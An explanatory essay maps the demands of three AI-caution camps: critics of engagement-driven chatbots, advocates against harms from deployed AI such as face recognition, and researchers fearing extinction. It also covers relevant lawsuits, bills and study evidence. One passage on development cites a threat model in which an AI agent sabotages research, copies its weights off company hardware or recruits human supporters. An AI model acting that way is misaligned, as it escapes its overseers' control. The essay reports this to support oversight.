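# The camps within AI caution: what each demands, where the demands conflict, and where they can be combined

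## What are the camps, and when do two demands conflict?

Several movements want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI). They have separate histories and ask companies and governments for different things. Their disagreements became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in 2023. The three most prominent camps are critics of the attention economy, advocates who work on harms from AI already in use, and researchers whose main fear is human extinction.

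Attention-economy critics trace harm to products designed to hold users' attention. They began with social media. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, wrote an internal presentation asking colleagues to distract people less. He thought that designing products to capture attention was wearing down people's focus, relationships and mental health. The presentation went viral and grew into a movement under the slogan "Time Well Spent", which prompted product changes at Facebook, Apple and Google, according to the Center for Humane Technology's profile page, *Tristan Harris*. Harris founded the Center, a nonprofit, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando in 2018. When generative AI arrived, the Center extended its criticism to AI companies because they work under incentives much like those of social media companies, according to its *About Us* page. The camp's newer targets are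 chatbots and AI companions, which play the part of a friend or partner.

Deployment-harm advocates, often called the AI ethics community, work on what existing AI systems do to workers, minorities, people under surveillance and the public. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the field took shape in the mid-2010s and gained energy in 2016, when researchers showed racial bias in facial recognition and in prison-sentencing tools. Its best-known figure is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020. Google fired her that year for writing a paper on the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which belongs to the same camp as Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute.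 Gebru distrusts talk of all-powerful machines. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders use it to escape liability under existing law: "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves.

Extinction-focused researchers fear that a future AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Most have in mind superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Justen traces the camp to the Extropians, an optimistic mailing list of the mid-1990s on which a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted machine superintelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to make such a machine benevolent. He never found a satisfying answer and now wants development stopped. That circle became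 the web forum LessWrong. A second strand came from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good on the best evidence, and from its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has put more than $530 million into AI risk. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that the same funder supports. After the open letters of 2023, the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the camp scientific credibility. Its members disagree about how far to go, and Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides them into two camps.

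### The chain from chips to business model

Every AI product comes at the end of a chain of steps, and the three camps want to intervene at different ones.

The chain starts with specialised chips and the data centres that house them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes proposals for ceilings on the computation a company may use, a global registry of computing power and identity checks on buyers. The firms that allocate clusters of chips for training also handle ordinary users' requests to finished models, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, so a limit on their capacity can affect a hospital's chatbot as well as a laboratory's next experiment.

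The next stage at which to intervene is development, which means training and improving models, before and apart from any release. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, gives reasons to intervene this early in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). An AI agent with goals its makers did not intend could sabotage research, copy its own parameters off the company's hardware or recruit human supporters. Some of that could happen during training, and a test just before release would not catch it.

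Companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Staff can also use a model to build its successor, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says this work is labelled research but functions as operations. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research argues that the exemption ends once a company deploys the system internally, but that is one reading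 of the text.

The next stage is release. "Deployment", used alone, means releasing, selling or using a model outside the group that built it. Some companies go further and publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of the policy debate about this stage has been over whether to regulate models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both and would regulate the large developers as companies.

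The business model the company builds on the released product comes last. A company that earns more the longer people use its product has a reason to design it to keep them using it.

| Link | Attention-economy critics | Deployment-harm advocates | Extinction-focused researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | – | Objections to environmental damage | Ceilings on computation, chip tracking |
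| Training | – | Consent for data, fair treatment of data workers | Slowing or stopping more powerful models |
| Internal use | – | – | Oversight before any release |
| Release | Better product design | Bans on particular uses, liability for harm | Safety tests |
| Business model | Incentives that do not reward capturing attention | Duties to the public alongside profit | – |

A dash marks a lack of emphasis, though individuals in each camp care about links where their column has a dash. In the top row, two camps focus on data centres for different reasons. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) reports that Gebru objects to their environmental toll and doubts that they are necessary, whereas extinction-focused researchers see them as a place to slow AI development. Only the extinction-focused camp emphasises internal use. A law whose duties began at release could therefore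 give the attention-economy critics and the deployment-harm advocates most of what they want without addressing the extinction-focused researchers' central fear.

The chain also helps distinguish at least two meanings of "pause". A development pause halts training or improvement beyond some limit, whether or not existing models stay on sale. A deployment pause halts the release or use of models, in general or in one sector such as schools, whether or not training continues. Pacing is milder than either, since companies or governments coordinate to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

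### Direct conflict and competition

Two demands are in direct conflict when meeting one prevents or undoes the other. If two people share a bedroom, and one wants the window open all night while the other wants it shut, neither money nor goodwill can satisfy both unless one of them changes their demand.

Competition between demands is weaker than conflict. Someone could meet both demands, but they compete for votes, money, attention or a place in a bill. A town that can pay for either a playground or a new library roof this year has competing demands, but next year's budget may cover the one left out.

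As a rough test, two demands conflict directly if even a legislature with unlimited time and money could not grant both. If it could, they only compete for time and money. Publishing a particular model's weights conflicts directly with keeping those same weights secret. A design code for children's chatbots and a ceiling on training runs only compete, because the legislature could easily grant both.

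Bargaining can make compatible demands conflict. In the United States, a federal law can block or override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. If a bill in Congress offered safety rules for frontier AI in exchange for ending state laws on chatbots, the people voting on it would have to choose between two demands that don't otherwise conflict. A different bill could remove the conflict.

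People also assert competition more often than they demonstrate it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out two models. In the first, the attention and money available for AI's effects on society are fixed, so whatever one field gains the other loses. In the second, attention to one field raises public interest in the whole subject enough to benefit the other field too. Which model is right is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between newspaper coverage, where interest can grow, and the hours in a legislative session, which are much harder to add to.

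The academic literature has mostly not sorted out which demands conflict. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for problems that ethics and safety researchers share and found many, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They deliberately set aside cases where the two fields' goals might be "mutually exclusive or zero-sum", which are the cases a legislator most needs help with.

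### Why "ethics against safety" is a caricature

Journalists and researchers often reduce all this to a feud between two sides. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of both sides in order to debunk them. In the stereotype, the ethics side cares about present social harms, sees their causes as social and thinks the excitement about AI is hype. The other side, called Alignment, cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

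People don't fit neatly into these two groups. Bristow and colleagues found that both groups distrust technology companies' commitment to responsibility, worry about competitive pressure, and support many of the same policies. Views on whether open models are dangerous, and on how much control anyone has over the direction of technology, also vary within both groups. The division also leaves out attention-economy critics, who object to present harm but whose history has little to do with research on algorithmic bias.

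The camps still have a real disagreement, which Bristow and colleagues trace to how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts that chance near zero will see spending to prevent it as waste, while someone who thinks it likely will see most other AI policy as secondary. Much of the quarrelling over money, urgency and good faith follows from these different estimates.

Co-authorship data also show a gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both. That count is generous, since a few keywords are enough to put an author in the mixed group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score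 3,555 papers, checked a sample by hand, and put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement, meaning the paper hardly addresses the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's framing outright, most of them from the ethics side. Neither study covers social media, where much of the fighting happens.

The phrase "AI safety" adds confusion because it has a broad sense and a narrow one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the broad sense the "Safety Conception". Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems, so bias, privacy and misinformation count as well as rogue machines. The narrow sense, their "Catastrophic Conception", restricts the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems. They show that researchers often claim to hold the broad conception but follow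 the narrow one in practice.

They favor the broad sense because the way a field is defined affects which researchers get money and which experts governments consult. A narrow definition can exclude specialists on discrimination when officials discuss "safety". This argument is persuasive, but the broad sense does not cover everything the deployment-harm advocates care about. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own account, it largely leaves out questions of power and legitimacy, as well as much work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. An advocate who objects to police facial recognition even when it works perfectly may not be asking for safety in either sense. Writers also disagree about which sense came first. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the phrase used to mean practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini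 think the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase.

Earlier maps of the field include more than two groups, though seldom the same ones. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* lists doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who fight present injustice; and warriors, who talk about national security and competition with China. Justen lists five groups: the safety and ethics groups, the "effective accelerationists" who want AI sooner, and two rival factions around President Trump, one close to the technology industry and one hostile to it. Both maps include people who want less restraint or none, and neither treats the attention-economy critics as a separate group.

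The camps also overlap. In September 2026 the founder of Google's trust and safety team called for a slowdown in AI development, citing the harm that social media had done to children, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media* (2026). That demand is more typical of the extinction-focused camp. Justen sees concern within the safety community spreading since 2023 to job loss, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies.

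The camps' names are in dispute. Bristow and colleagues object that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool doesn't endanger the people it misidentifies. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" as a label for extinction risk because many experts expect the decisive advances within years. In a post that OODA Loop reproduced, the linguist Emily Bender rejected the framing altogether, calling it ahistorical to speak of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics.

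## What do critics of the attention economy want from AI companies?

Critics of the attention economy base their demands of AI companies on their case against social media. They argue that a company earns more when people spend longer on its product, so its designers test and refine whatever keeps people there. The features that work best, they say, tend to exploit weaknesses that users find hard to resist, such as the need for approval. In their view, people lose sleep, concentration and time with friends as a result.

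Anyone who accepts the first two steps still needs evidence for the others. A product can hold people's attention because it is useful, and someone can spend hours on it without being harmed.

A social network that sells advertising generally earns more when people spend more time on it. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing directly from a longer conversation, and it has to pay for the computing power behind every reply. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* describes a different incentive, in which emotionally dependent users keep chatting and the company collects more data, which it uses to make its products more powerful. In the podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the Center's policy director, Camille Carlton, describes a shift from social media's "race to attention" to a "race to intimacy". In this new race, companies seek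 market dominance first and profit later.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies could end up with dependent users without anyone wanting them. Companies tune their models on the preferences people express after single conversations, and in a single conversation, people find a warm, chatty model more appealing. The researchers had a language model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

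### From the news feed to the artificial friend

Tristan Harris and his colleagues at the Center extended the argument by pointing to design choices. Chatbots use the first person and human speech patterns, and some have a backstory. Carlton adds that a chatbot, unlike any human friend, is available at any hour and keeps validating what the user believes.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, came to AI through his work on childhood. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage anxiety and depression. In an April 2026 talk, *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, he says that humans are "ultrasocial" and bond by eating, laughing and moving together, and that social media crowded out those experiences during puberty, when the brain is rewiring itself. He thinks a chatbot inside a teddy bear could do more harm, because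 a small child attaches to whoever responds most reliably, and a chatbot can respond more reliably than a busy parent.

Haidt would reject artificial friends even if companies could supply excellent ones, because then nobody would depend on us. His objection applies whatever the business model, so a redesigned product might satisfy Harris and still be one that Haidt would keep away from children.

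### What they ask for

The Center's most developed demand is that the law treat AI as a product, like a car, so that people harmed by a chatbot can sue over its defective design. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Areas of Work*, it published a framework in 2024 that adapts existing product liability law to AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would define AI as a product in federal law. The Center also opposes legal personhood for AI, because a victim cannot collect damages from a chatbot.

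Besides liability, the Center wants a duty of care, a legal obligation to anticipate harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Companies would have to meet this obligation whether or not anyone sues, so their care would not depend only on the financial incentive that liability creates.

Its design demand is more ambitious. The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, drawn from an expert panel that met in April 2026, calls for a ban on "dangerous and deceptive anthropomorphic designs", that is, designs that make a machine seem human. The ban would protect adults as well as children. Harris calls it a "Prevent Her law", after the film in which a man falls in love with his AI. A statute would have to draw a line somewhere between a chatbot that writes "I", which is probably neither dangerous nor deceptive, and one that insists it is a real woman who misses you, which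 is arguably both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes a milder version, in which young users get a less human-seeming chatbot by default.

Haidt focuses on age limits. He wants countries to follow Australia and raise the minimum age for opening a social media account to 16, and he wants minors to have no product that conveys that it understands or cares about them. According to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, recommended that no one under 18 use social AI companions and that age checks go beyond asking users how old they are.

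Haidt would also require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it to children. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) offers a legal model for this. American regulators already make companies prove that drugs and medical devices are safe and effective before sale, and AI companions could face similar rules.

Proof before sale also appears in the broadest statement so far. In July 2026, just before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts called on governments to adopt ten measures to make AI safe for children. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights group, coordinated the statement, and Amnesty International joined it. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) lists these measures among the ten:

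- Precertification, under which companies must show that systems affecting children are safe before they reach the market.
- Accountability when products contribute to violations of children's rights, with meaningful penalties.
- A ban on manipulative design, especially design that exploits children's vulnerabilities or encourages engagement and dependency.
- An end to the commercial exploitation of children, including misuse of their images, voices, biometric information, school records and behavioural data.

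The coalition presents these as ways for governments to carry out duties they already accepted under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It makes the engagement argument in general form, blaming commercial incentives for unsafe products and faulting governments for acting only after each harm. Children had a different priority. In a related consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, their biggest concern was the algorithmic spread of fake information, which 68% named.

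### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after an intimate relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. She allowed product liability claims for alleged defects in the app's design, but not for the ideas expressed through it. Her ruling did not finally resolve either question. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

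OpenAI now faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT, sued the company in 2025, and the Center for Humane Technology has worked on both their case and Setzer's. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a 2026 suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits in San Francisco in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, reports wrongful-death cases pending in several states.

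Causation will be hard to prove, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot at length may already be in crisis. But the families only have to show that a particular design contributed to a particular death, not that chatbots harm people on average. Plaintiffs are using the same theory against social media. In August 2026, 29 state attorneys general went to court in Oakland, accusing Meta of addicting children and harming their mental health, according to Fair Observer.

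### Bills and laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires much less than the critics want. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and must have procedures for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis hotlines (Oduro, 2026, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*). For children, the chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours and may not engage in sexual conduct (Public Knowledge, *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*). The law still lets children use companions, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from chatbots unless the company could ensure that their conversations would not be harmful. He thought it might shut children out of AI altogether.

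New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing S 9051, which prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the state attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill for a federal ban on emotionally immersive AI companions for minors, comes closest in Congress to Haidt's position. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* calls it "the starting point, not the ceiling". Other bills are less restrictive. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, targets harmful content, emotional dependence and the exploitation of children's data, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by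 Curtis* (2026). The bipartisan CHATBOT Act, which centers on parental controls, had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by August, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026).

The House and Senate disagree about how strong a children's online safety law should be. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of measures on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. There is a separate dispute over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws.

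McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies have pushed for state rules that exempt some of their key products. Narrow definitions could have the same effect, because a law that covers only "companion" products may miss most AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% reported using a product built for companionship. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people use as companions isn't meaningful for policy. This is a good reason to regulate design features instead of product categories.

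### How strong is the evidence?

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether human-like design creates attachment. They adjusted an open-weight model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

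The friendlier versions made people more attached. Participants reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by a similar margin. They rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate one extra such case for every 23 people who get a friendly model instead of a cold one.

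Yet using a friendlier model for a month had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. So for adults who chat a few minutes a day, the trial supports the third step of the engagement argument but not the fourth. It also complicates the design demand, because moderately friendly versions produced the strongest attachment and the most effusive one put people off. A ban on extreme human-likeness might therefore still allow the designs that create the most attachment.

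*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different topics. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted more, and no group went without a chatbot. The randomised comparison of voice and text is awkward for the critics, because the engaging voice drew the most use, about six minutes a day against four for text, but at equal usage its users were less emotionally dependent than the text users.

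In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and sustained use was linked to lower well-being, mostly because those users spent less time with other people in person. The indirect effects were tiny, around 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so isolation may have led people to chat more. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that at least some users can stop.

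Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot over a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one comparison in which a companion did about as well as a human stranger, and another in which daily texting with a companion eased loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. Companions could relieve loneliness after a session and still cause harm over a year.

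The older dispute over social media is similar. Haidt relies on dozens of experiments in which people randomly assigned to cut their use sharply for at least a week became less anxious and depressed. These experiments are causal evidence, but most participants were young adults, and the effects of a short break may not reveal much about growing up online. Sceptics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers argue that large studies of adolescents find small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, still publishes replies to critics who call the worry a moral panic. The experiments make it hard to argue that social media has no effect, but they don't establish Haidt's larger claim that it caused most of the rise in teenage mental illness.

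### Objections and replies

The critics' most obvious problem is weak evidence, especially about children. The chatbot trials by Kirk's and Fang's teams enrolled adults, and the Virginia report calls the scientific evidence on minors limited. Even on Haidt's side, a note to After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* describes the research literature as "very sparse". Haidt answers that scientists can take decades to agree on such harms, so parents and legislators should presume that a technology which radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows it is safe. This rule is defensible if children lose little by waiting. It is less persuasive for a lonely teenager with nobody else to talk to, and 12% of American teenagers in one survey had used a companion for emotional or mental health support. The best argument for early limits is that a legislature can relax them later,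 but teenagers harmed in the meantime cannot repeat their adolescence.

Age limits also reduce privacy. To exclude minors, a company must find out which users are minors, which may mean checking every adult too. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes age checks for all users and proposes instead that operating systems offer a "child flag" that parents could turn on. Supporters of stricter checks reply that children lie about their age, and that an opt-in flag protects only those whose parents set it. The privacy objection is especially strong against the Center for Humane Technology, which also campaigns for control over personal data. Age checks built into the phone, which Harris welcomes, could ease the problem if apps learned only that a user is under 18.

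Free-speech advocates at Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, agree with Newsom that a near-ban could unjustly restrict children's expression. Critics of the industry answer, much as Judge Conway did, that they want to regulate a product's design, not its ideas. That distinction works well for break reminders or bots that pretend to be human, but less well for flattery, because a rule against telling users what they want to hear partly restricts what a chatbot may say. ITIF goes further and warns legislators against scapegoating such "sycophancy" at all.

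### What the demands leave alone

A company could meet nearly all these demands and keep training more powerful models. Liability applies after someone is injured, and age limits govern who may use a finished product. Limits on human-like design would affect the last stages of training, when companies set a model's manner, but would not restrict what the model can do. Precertification might delay a release without affecting what the company does with the model internally.

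In its *Roadmap*, the Center now also asks for independent safety testing and international limits on AI that operates beyond human control, and Harris has signed a statement against superintelligence. These positions need arguments beyond the one about engagement, because a model still in training has no users to keep engaged.

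## What do advocates focused on harms from deployed AI want?

Deployment-harm advocates mostly defend people on whom somebody else uses AI, while the attention-economy critics mostly defend people who chose to use a product. The people these advocates defend include suspects whose photographs the police run through a database and workers whose employers use software to calculate their pay. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us".

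These advocates argue that companies sell unreliable systems as powerful ones, and that the resulting harm falls on people with little power, who often don't know that software judged them and have nobody to appeal to.

The claims about power and unreliability could each be true without the other. A face-matching program that never made a mistake could still help a government track its critics. AI Now focuses mainly on power, and expects the industry's plans to hurt the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender put more weight on unreliability, and that argument has held up less well.

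### From bias audits to "stochastic parrots"

The claim about unreliability grew out of audits, in which researchers run a commercial system on cases with known answers and compare its errors across groups of people. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three companies' programs for guessing someone's gender from a photograph. Each program misjudged lighter-skinned men at most 1% of the time, but the worst misjudged darker-skinned women almost 35% of the time. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the programs in a 2019 paper and found that all three companies had cut their errors.

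Gebru, Bender and two colleagues then wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper over which Google had fired Gebru. They argued that a language model strings words together according to probability, without grasping their meaning, and that readers mistake its fluency for understanding. They also objected to training the models on text from the internet, which "represents hegemonic views", as Gebru told Democracy Now! in August 2026.

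Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made the argument to general readers in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), the host cited a study of 25,000 workers in which AI users saved only 3% of their time. That study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is now much harder to argue that they are all unreliable.

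AI Now has also had to adjust its argument. In 2025 it wrote that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon. A year later its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, acknowledged to a Senate committee that AI firms' revenues were growing quickly. She objected instead that the American people "absorb all of the downside risks" of the boom, including higher prices and lost jobs (West 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Four companies expect to invest about $700 billion this year, increasingly with borrowed money, and West asked Congress to stop a bailout that she said had arguably begun.

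### Existing law

One of the camp's demands is that AI companies be held liable under existing laws. On 1 October 2026, Gebru told Democracy Now! that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody will hold them "liable through existing laws". Two days earlier, Musk and Amodei had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

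Laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products already apply to companies that sell software, and courts can enforce them without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

Judges have started to apply existing law to AI. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, has no automatic immunity from the suit at this stage. Osorio is suing the detective, but Gebru wants the companies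 held responsible too. A victim of police error may find it much easier to name the officer than to prove what was wrong with the software.

Lawsuits also come late. In August 2026, prosecutors across 47 states announced a settlement in which Meta will pay at least $12 billion over claims that it deliberately designed addictive products. Amba Kak, who leads AI Now with West, welcomed it as the least Meta could do. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), she said "We cannot be relying on fines" and asked for "rules of the road" that apply to the business model. Kak and Gebru differ mostly in emphasis, since legislatures can write new rules while courts enforce existing ones.

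### Bans on particular uses

The camp wants some uses of AI banned. Its most developed campaign is against face recognition, which compares a picture of a face with a database of known faces. In New York, 27 organisations have joined Ban the Scan, which backs two city council bills and four state bills covering police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed the council bill on businesses, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a member of the coalition. Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis already have bans.

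One of the coalition's examples is Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which used face recognition to turn lawyers away at the door. Accuracy was not the problem, since the software worked and a more accurate version would have led the arena to turn away more lawyers.

In Britain the argument is about live face recognition, in which police cameras scan passers-by and check their faces against a watchlist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, joined Liberty, Big Brother Watch and others in asking Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

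Advocates also object to the use of AI on migrants. The British government has decided to use software that guesses age from a face to assess asylum-seeking children. *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) reports that EFF, Human Rights Watch and more than 60 other groups want the government to stop. A wrong guess could lead officials to treat a child as an adult. This demand is in tension with the age limits that attention-economy critics want for chatbots, because companies can use the same kind of software to enforce those limits.

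An older precedent in welfare dates from 2020, when a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a program that combined personal data to flag likely benefit fraud, ruling that it violated the right to private life. In the United States, the AI Now Institute wants campaigns against the use of AI to hollow out child services, housing and health care. In its 2025 roadmap, it singled out the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Musk.

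Since 2013, the coalition Stop Killer Robots has sought a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Other groups ask for less. The signatories of an October 2026 human-rights letter object to military uses of AI that break the laws of war, an objection that doesn't cover uses that comply with them.

### Assessment, workers and refusal

An impact assessment requires an organisation to work out whom a system could harm, and how, before using it. The European Union's AI Act requires such assessments from public bodies that use high-risk systems. According to the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed in November 2026 to the field of risk assessment, which already has rigorous standards and methods. An assessment prevents harm only if somebody can refuse to go ahead because of it, and an agency that has already bought the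 software has a strong reason to find the risks acceptable.

Workers want protection from AI and some control over it. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and advocacy groups warn of surveillance, discrimination and lost livelihoods. They want federal law to set minimum protections that states can exceed. The Future of Life Institute, which belongs to the extinction-focused camp and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, signed the letter to Congress after it was sent.

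The letter does not ask for a right to veto an employer's AI, though unions have come closer to that in bargaining. The Writers Guild of America West, one of the signatories, struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a rule that studios cannot require writers to use AI. AI Now's roadmap makes worker organising one of its five strategies, partly because workers inside an agency or hospital can protect the public as well as themselves. DAIR applies the idea to AI's supply chain through the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label and sort training data lead research into their own workplaces.

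Some advocates would rather keep AI out of certain settings. The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! that she and a group of researchers and technologists had recently launched The AI Resist List, a project to track and reshape the spread of AI around the world. Opposition to data centres is the most visible form of refusal. AI Now wants investment in public goods "without AI at the center".

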